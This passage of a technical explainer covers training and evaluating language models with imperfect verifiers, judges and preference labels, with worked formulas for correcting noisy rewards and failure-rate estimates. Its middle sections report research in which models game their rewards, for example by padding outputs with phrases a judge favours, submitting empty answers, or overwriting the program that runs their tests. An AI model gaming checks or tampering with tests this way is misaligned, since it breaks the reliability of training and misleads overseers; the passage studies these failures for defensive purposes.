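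The two runs with J = 0.3 show that the type of error also matters. False positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper takes this as support for its result about tails, but that result predicts the opposite, since only false negatives lengthen the tail. The model was still far from the tail, though, with more than 80% of its answers wrong. When 87% of the answers to a question are wrong, the full equation predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives. The advantage reverses once fewer than half of the answers are wrong. The experiment therefore fits the equation but not the paper's explanation.

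Many developers also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting version. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, this penalty stops p at a value above zero that depends on J, so noise lowers the model's final accuracy no matter how long training lasts.

Errors with the same J can also have different effects depending on how they are grouped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. When they flipped the test results of whole groups together, the average reward late in training stayed within one point of the clean score of 0.890 at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% noise extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

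Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage exactly, so at a flip rate η the average update is 1 − 2η times the clean one. Flipping answers separately also changes the mean and standard deviation GRPO uses to compare them. At a 10% flip rate, where J was 0.8 for both kinds of flip, the best reward was 0.864 with separate flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 without noise. Plesner and colleagues did only two runs with separate flips, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

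### A wrong answer that the checker prefers

The equation assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose instead that 10% of wrong answers use a trick that the checker always accepts, and that it rejects all other wrong answers. It still accepts 80% of right answers, so the false-positive rate is 10%, the false-negative rate is 20%, and J is 0.7 as before.

Training gradually removes ordinary wrong answers because they never earn a reward, which leaves only right answers and wrong answers that use the trick. The checker accepts 80% of the right answers and 100% of these wrong ones, so J falls to −0.2. By Rad and colleagues' equation, the trick then spreads until it replaces the right answers. J was positive before training only because most wrong answers did not yet use the trick.

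If the trick has become very rare by then, it can take longer than the training run to spread, because the rate depends on p². The damage it does in practice therefore depends on how often the model uses the trick at the start and how much more reward the trick earns than other answers.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this kind of error in arithmetic tasks by having the checker accept wrong answers with a particular feature. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the results. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. A feature that got wrong answers accepted only half the time did not come to dominate the model's answers, because it earned too little extra reward.

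Models also learn to exploit such weaknesses in real judges. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment in which the judge was a language model that tended to approve answers opening with a phrase typical of reasoning. After training, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". They also review tests by Li and colleagues in which training against another judge collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

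A checker can have persistent false positives that a model doesn't learn to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied wrong programs that an existing test suite accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20, and that they did not become more common over 800 steps. A team can tell whether a model is learning to exploit such errors by having a better checker score some of its answers during training. If the ordinary reward rises and the better checker's score doesn't, the model is gaining reward from the ordinary checker's errors.

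Periodic correct rewards help less than one might expect. In the arithmetic tasks, with a perfect checker at every tenth step, learning was only delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing collapse required a perfect checker at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that fooled the ordinary checker.

### Labels that repeat the model's mistakes

An answer key can also reward a wrong answer every time. Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong labels came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that many of the labels treated as wrong were correct.

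The labels were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers that a checker had rejected. Some of these answers were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one, or because the checker failed to recognize the right answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then compared the labels with those lists using a mathematics checker and a GPT-5 judge. They removed the 16.4% of the data whose labels were judged correct, which left 12,769 problems.

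Some of the supposedly wrong labels may still be correct. In Zhu and Kang's first random sample, 8 of 20 were correct, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the true share of correct labels were 16.4%. But they found no errors when they checked 100 of the final judge's decisions by hand.

With every label wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels, 10.0 points lower on problems from the AIME competition, and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong to 9.8 when all of them were.

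These labels were especially harmful because they repeated the model's mistakes. The model received 149% more reward on average from the wrong labels than from the correct ones, since it already tended to give those wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang found a similar loss with human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

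### How far the two papers agree

Rad and colleagues decided independently whether to flip each verdict, so when J was positive, right answers to any question still earned more reward on average than wrong ones. Zhu and Kang used persistent errors, meaning that a wrong label stayed wrong every time the model saw the question.

Rad and colleagues' equation accounts for much of the conflict if J is calculated separately for each question. Suppose half of the labels are wrong, and on those questions 20% of the model's wrong answers match the label. Averaged over all questions, the checker accepts 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.4. But J is 1 on questions with right labels and −0.2 on questions with wrong labels. The equation then predicts that the model will learn right answers to the first half and wrong answers to the second. Using the average J would wrongly predict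 slower progress on all questions.

A wrong label does less harm if the model rarely gives that same wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used a model's most common answer to each question as the label. At the start, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label and were correctly rejected.

The equation doesn't fully explain Zhu and Kang's results. When every label was wrong, J was negative for every question, yet the trained model was slightly better than the untrained one on its first attempt. It probably gained from learning the required format, which the equation doesn't include. When the labels were random integers, almost no answer could earn a reward, so the equation predicts little change, but accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. One possible reason is that a chance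 match in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9, but Zhu and Kang didn't test this.

The choice of model and benchmark can also make noise look harmless. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the benchmark was in Qwen's training data. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. Zhu and Kang's tests included competition problems newer than their model's last update, which makes the losses they found more credible.

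Neither result supports a single tolerable error rate. A developer who finds that 20% of rewards are wrong still has to check whether the same questions or answers repeatedly get wrong rewards.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can adjust the update. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give two methods. Backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

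$$\hat r=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}.$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.143. A right answer then receives 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and a wrong answer receives 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. These are the averages a perfect checker would give. As J approaches zero, dividing by it makes the rewards larger, so the updates become erratic.

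Forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It weights the update by FNR for an accepted answer and by FNR − 1 for a rejected one, which gives 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right answers more likely.

GRPO's normalization would undo the backward correction, because standardizing 1.286 and −0.143 gives the same advantages as standardizing 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update. Their comparison with ordinary GRPO thus changes both the normalization and the rewards, and some of the gain could come from the change in normalization.

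In the tests with real checkers, a rule-based program checked answers to mathematics problems. A small language model, TinyV, then reviewed a sample of the rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Rules, with rejected answers reviewed | Review and forward correction |
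|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Forward correction raised results by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. Using a language model as the judge gave worse results than using the rules for all four models. Gupta and Joshi report error rates on MATH-500 that help to explain this. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

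Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on an answer's format. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right ones in one format and 45% in the other. Average accuracy was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training without correction, 31.2% with backward correction and 31.9% with forward correction. Training without correction lowered accuracy even though J was positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35), contrary to Rad and colleagues' prediction.

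Forward correction is also less sensitive to a wrong estimate of the error rate. Backward correction worked well when Cai and colleagues underestimated the total noise, but got worse the more they overestimated it, because the denominator shrank. The estimates need updating during training because a checker's error rate can change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

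Neither method can compensate for a wrong answer key. On a mislabeled question, the checker always accepts the wrong answer on the key and always rejects the right one, and both corrections still favor accepted answers over rejected ones. Zhu and Kang gave forward correction the true noise rate, but it did not consistently outperform ordinary GRPO. When half of the labels were wrong, forward correction and four other modified training methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean labels, and only correcting the labels worked.

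### Flipped preference pairs

When no program can check an answer, developers often train on pairs of responses in which a rater has marked the better one. A reward model learns to give each response a score. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Yang and colleagues describe as the usual choice, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores, m:

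$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

If raters flip a random share η of the labels, A wins with probability η + (1 − 2η)P instead of P, and the reward model fits this lower probability. When η is 24.5%, the rate implied by Anthropic's agreement figures, a true preference of 95% looks like 73%, and the difference in scores shrinks from 2.94 to 0.99. However much better A is, its observed share of wins can't exceed 75.5%, so the difference in scores can't exceed 1.13.

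Random flips therefore leave the better response ahead in each pair, but they shrink large differences in score more than small ones. This can change which style of answer scores better on average across many prompts. Suppose that a new style is slightly better on 90% of prompts, where people would prefer it 60% of the time, and disastrous on the other 10%, where they would prefer it 0.1% of the time. With true labels, the average change in score is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 6.91, or about −0.33. With 24.5% of labels flipped, it is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 1.12, or about +0.07. If the model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, training on the noisy scores will teach it the harmful style. More labels won't help, because the shrinkage is not a sampling error.

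Yang and colleagues found that in simulated walking tasks, scores learned from preferences were bunched closer to the middle of the range than the true rewards. They attribute this to reward over-optimization, so flipped labels aren't the only possible cause of smaller differences between scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability before training. The loss for each pair is −ln P, where P is now the probability that the model assigns to the labeled winner. The pull on the difference in scores is 1 − P, so pairs that contradict what the model has learned have the strongest pull. When the model gives the better response a 95% probability of winning, a correctly labeled pair has a pull of 0.05 and a flipped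 one has a pull of 0.95.

A developer can change the loss to allow for flips. The table compares three changes with the ordinary loss when η = 24.5%, people always prefer the better response, and the model currently favors it with 95% confidence.

| Loss | Formula | Pull toward the labeled winner if the label is true | If it is flipped | Average pull toward the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
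| Ordinary | −ln P | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.20 |
| Smoothed | −(1 − η) ln P − η ln(1 − P) | −0.20 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Unbiased | [−(1 − η) ln P + η ln(1 − P)] / (1 − 2η) | 0.53 | 1.43 | 0.05 |
| Flips in the model | −ln[(1 − η)P + η(1 − P)] | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.003 |

With the ordinary loss, flipped labels lower the model's confidence to 75.5%. Smoothing treats every label as doubtful, which keeps the model from becoming too sure of any one pair. But it doesn't undo the effect of the flips, and on average it lowers the confidence further, to 63%.

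The unbiased loss works like backward correction and restores the average pull of clean labels. It is risky if the model can memorize individual pairs, because its pull on a single pair never drops below 0.48. A flipped label therefore keeps pushing the model toward the wrong response, however confident the model becomes. The last loss builds the flips into the predicted label. This removes most of the pull of labels that the model strongly contradicts, but it also slows learning, and a model that starts with a confident mistake will be slow to correct it.

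All three changes assume the same flip rate for every pair. If raters flip labels mainly when the worse response is longer, the model can learn to prefer longer responses, and a single value of η won't prevent this. Gupta and Joshi describe tests of preference-based reinforcement learning with errors that depended on features of the responses. These errors badly hurt a leading noise-robust method in some settings, and a method with no explicit protection against noise often did better. Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their method, which doesn't fit a reward model, remained robust to noisy preferences, but they tested it on simulated robots.

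Correcting for wrong feedback can work when the error rates are estimated from verified examples. In 2025 experiments reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Mansouri and colleagues used reward models to judge answers to mathematics problems and estimated the models' error rates from a labeled calibration set. Correcting for these errors raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, so a correction that assumed the two rates were equal would have been wrong.

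### Damage beyond the mislabeled items

A mistake bound covers only a learner's wrong answers to the inputs in its sequence. A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so false labels can also change how it behaves on questions whose labels were correct.

The losses Zhu and Kang found were of this kind, because they tested the models on problems outside the training data. The models trained on wrong labels also wrote shorter answers. On AIME problems, answers averaged 1,343 tokens (short pieces of text) after training on clean labels. The average was 76 tokens lower with 10% of labels wrong, and it fell to 932 with all of them wrong. Zhu and Kang interpret the shorter answers as weaker reasoning. Length alone doesn't prove that, but accuracy also fell.

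When allowed several attempts at each problem, the model trained entirely on wrong labels solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model, although it did slightly better with a single attempt.

Noisy rewards in mathematics can also lower a model's performance in another subject. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 with the uncorrected rewards. Gupta and Joshi list this as a loss of general capability.

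A small share of bad examples can be enough to start a harmful habit. Khalifa and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, first trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating by interfering with the tests. They then used reinforcement learning in a setting where a model could overwrite the program that ran its tests. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Without the worked solutions, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their true performance only leveled off.

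At its peak, cheating appeared in 80 to 90% of answers. Both the 1.2% of bad examples and the reinforcement learning that followed contributed to this, since the reinforcement learning rewarded cheating each time it appeared. Removing the solutions that cheated, rather than only those that failed the tests, prevented the models from inheriting the habit. Filtering training data with the same faulty tests would keep the examples that cause the cheating.

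## Deciding when the corrections can stop

When the teacher is truthful, the learner can stop as soon as the teacher has no counterexample left. A fallible teacher makes this signal unreliable. A judge with a false-positive rate of 2.3%, as in the FAR.AI audit, will report about 23 failures in every 1,000 responses from a model that never fails, so reports keep coming after there is nothing left to fix. If the judge misses a whole kind of failure, the reports can stop while the model still gets those cases wrong.

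### Stopping with a short list of rules

If at most k labels are false, a learner with a short list of rules can stop once every rule but one disagrees with more than k labels. In the earlier example with eight threshold rules, suppose rule 6 is the target and at most one label is false. Two labels of 0 at point 5 eliminate rules 1 to 5, and two labels of 1 at point 6 eliminate rules 7 and 8. A false label adds at most one question, so five labels are always enough.

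Under random noise the learner can't be certain, but it can choose its risk. Suppose two rules remain and each label is independently wrong with probability η. The learner keeps asking about an input on which the rules differ until one rule has matched L more labels than the other. It then picks the wrong rule with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^L}.$$

At η = 24.5%, requiring a lead of five gives a 0.4% chance of error and takes about ten labels on average. If errors persist, the same wrong label can come back five times in a row, causing the learner to stop with the wrong rule.

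A language model has no such list of alternatives, so a team has to estimate how often the current version still fails.

### Correcting the flagged share

Let π be the share of responses that are real failures and F the share that the judge flags. The judge flags a real failure with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is its false-negative rate, and flags a safe response with probability FPR, its false-positive rate. Therefore

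$$F=\pi(1-\text{FNR})+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}=\text{FPR}+\pi(1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}),$$

and solving for π gives

$$\pi=\frac{F-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The denominator is Youden's index J, so the formula is undefined for a judge that does no better than chance.

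Suppose a judge with the FAR.AI error rates, 2.3% for false positives and 23.6% for false negatives, flags 300 of 10,000 responses, or 3.0%. The corrected failure rate is (3.0 − 2.3)/74.1, or about 0.94%, less than a third of the flagged share.

If the judge flags only 2% of responses, the formula gives a negative failure rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports zero in such cases. Its classifier looked for similar pairs in reviews of scientific papers and wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar (3.2%), so any flagged share below 3.2% becomes an estimate of zero. That estimate still needs a confidence interval, because 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, a flagged share of 3% would mean that about 2% of pairs really were similar.

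### Why judging more responses doesn't help

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its 95% margin is

$$\frac{1.96}{J}\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_{\text{safe}}}+\frac{\pi^2\,\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}{m_{\text{fail}}}},$$

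where n is the number of responses the judge has scored, and people have labeled m_safe safe responses and m_fail failures to measure its error rates.

Only the first term shrinks as the judge scores more responses. If the team measured the 2.3% false-positive rate on 300 safe responses, that rate has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, which becomes 2.3 points of failure rate after dividing by J = 0.741. If the team also has 250 labeled failures, the estimated failure rate of 0.94% has a margin of 2.31 points after 10,000 judgments and 2.27 after a million. The true failure rate could be anything from zero to about 3%, so the team can't certify that it is below 1%.

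More labels would help, but the number needed rises quickly as the margin shrinks. When the failure rate is near zero, a margin of half a percentage point takes about 6,300 labeled safe responses, and a tenth of a point takes about 157,000. Labeling safe responses helps most when failures are rare, because almost all of the uncertainty then comes from the false-positive rate.

Leaving the judge out can give a more precise estimate. If people label 300 random responses from a model that fails 1% of the time, the margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, half that of the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues worked out when each approach is more precise for the same number of human labels, assuming unlimited automated judgments. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both safe and failing responses improves precision only if the failure rate is above about 17%. For a judge that is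 right 99% of the time, the threshold is about 1%.

Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The corrected intervals on Chatbot Arena contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but at 18 to 27 percentage points, they were too wide to distinguish similar models.

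### Combining human and automated labels

Prediction-powered inference instead starts with the share of a large sample that the judge flags, then adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on a small sample. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, so with the best weight, its estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

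Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better when people label a random sample. Even with unlimited automated verdicts, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge is right no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, and at least half the time, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge at most doubles the value of the human labels.

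The table applies the formula to a judge with the FAR.AI error rates.

| True failure rate | What 300 human labels are worth with unlimited verdicts from the judge |
|---|---|
| 10% | 688 labels |
| 1% | 368 labels |
| 0.1% | 307 labels |

The judge helps least when the team is closest to stopping. At a 1% failure rate, it is right on 97.5% of responses, but marking every response a success would be right on 99%. Most of the judge's flags are false by then, so they are little help in finding the remaining failures.

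On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found gains below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the gain stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. The limit is looser if judging is much easier than the task. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the labels by up to four. Choosing which responses people label, instead of sampling uniformly, can also help somewhat.

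Prediction-powered inference also needs human labels on the model's ordinary output. With labels from the FAR.AI audit, where 246 of the 600 responses were failures and the judge flagged 196, the simple version of the method would add 8.3 points to any flagged share, turning 3% into an estimated failure rate of 11.3%. The Rogan-Gladen correction turns the same 3% into 0.94%, because it depends on the judge's two error rates and not on how common failures were in the audit. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations.

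### Error rates that change between versions

The Rogan-Gladen correction still assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new responses as on the labeled ones. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that these rates differed greatly between the models being judged. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models there could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough gap in J made the corrected comparison less accurate than the judge's raw verdicts.

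Every revision in a correction loop produces a new model, so the judge's error rates can also change between rounds. Suppose a patch changes the style of the model's answers and the judge's false-positive rate falls from 2.3% to 1.3%. If the model still fails on 1.3% of responses, the judge flags about 2.3% of them, and correcting for the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of zero. If the false-positive rate rises instead, a model with no failures left will seem to need more patches.

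The mix of topics matters too. Timm and colleagues found false-positive rates from 0% to 7.6% and false-negative rates from 11% to 33% across subject areas. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in a maximum-likelihood estimate. One version lets those rates vary between kinds of output, which requires enough labels for each kind.

Errors in the human labels also affect the estimated failure rate. Using the error rates measured before reviewers corrected the FAR.AI labels, a flagged share of 3% would give a failure rate of about 0.1% instead of 0.9%. Labels from another model are an even weaker standard. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories used to check a judge, and a model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures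 mostly measure agreement with that model.

### A stopping rule based on human checks

Once the interval around the corrected estimate includes zero, more automated flags won't show whether to stop. The team can instead set a maximum tolerable failure rate in advance and have people check a fresh random sample of responses. For a 1% limit, they need 299 responses with no failures, because a model that fails more than 1% of the time would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time.

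Repeating the check after every patch makes it more likely that a faulty version will pass by luck. If ten successive versions are each wrong on 1% of examples, the chance that at least one passes the check is about 40%. Angluin's schedule prevents this by requiring a larger sample for each successive version.

If reviewers miss one failure in five, a pass under this rule shows only that the failure rate is below 1.25%. If they wrongly report 1% of safe responses, a perfect model will fail the check 95% of the time. A second reviewer should therefore examine each reported failure without knowing the first verdict, which takes little work because there are few reports. But the second reviewer may also dismiss real failures, so the team has to measure how often the whole procedure misses known failures.

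### Warning signs in the log

A learner can detect teacher errors in its log of past corrections without asking for new labels. The clearest sign is an input with contradictory labels. If an input has three labels of 1 and two of 0, at least two of the five are false, whatever the target is. The sum of these smaller counts over all inputs is the minimum number of false labels in the log. This assumes that the log records everything that affects the right answer, such as the date or the earlier conversation.

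Most inputs in a language model's log appear only once, so a team also has to compare near-identical ones. These comparisons are weaker evidence because a small change can alter the right answer, as when a question about the legal driving age names a different country. For automated judges, the team can repeat the same judgment with the responses in a different order or the criteria reworded. Ba and colleagues separate shifts that such a change causes across a whole panel, which suggest a problem with how the question is put, from shifts in a single judge, which suggest a problem with that judge.

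Patches that the team later reverses are another warning sign. A reversal can happen because the first correction was false and a later, true one undid it. It can also happen when both corrections were true but the first patch was too broad. For example, a team might teach a model to refuse a dangerous chemistry question, find that it now refuses homework questions too, and undo the change. The team should therefore check whether the two corrections conflict on the same case before concluding that the teacher made a mistake.

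A third sign is the smallest number of corrections one would have to drop for some rule in the class to fit the rest. Suppose the target is in the class. With a truthful teacher, this number then stays at zero. Under an error budget of k it never exceeds k, and under random noise it keeps growing as the log of corrections gets longer. Steady growth therefore shows that the teacher is still making errors.

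Without that assumption, the learner can't tell from the count whether the teacher is wrong or the class lacks the target. Suppose that in the threshold example, the log always gives points 4, 5 and 6 the label 1 and the other points the label 0. The best threshold rule is rule 4, which disagrees with the log only on point 7, so after 100 passes through the seven points, the learner has to drop 100 corrections. The target might be rule 4, with a teacher who always mislabels point 7. Or every label might be true and the target might answer 1 only on points 4 to 6, which no threshold rule does. Both explanations produce the same log, so no calculation on it can separate them. Anahtarci notes that, in general, if errors can follow any pattern, the labels don't determine which part comes from the target and which from the noise.

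Contradictory labels on identical inputs must come from false corrections rather than a class that is too narrow, because no rule gives one input two labels. If the learner has to drop 100 corrections and contradictions account for 60 of them, at least 60 labels are false. The other 40 could come from persistent errors or from a class that is too narrow. Enlarging the class until everything fits doesn't show which, because a larger class can also fit persistent errors. The five-state automaton did this when it treated one false answer as an exception. A language model can memorize so many corrections that its count of dropped corrections might stay near zero even when many labels are false. Someone has to check the disputed labels against a source other than the original teacher, then fix the labels if they are wrong or the class if they are right.
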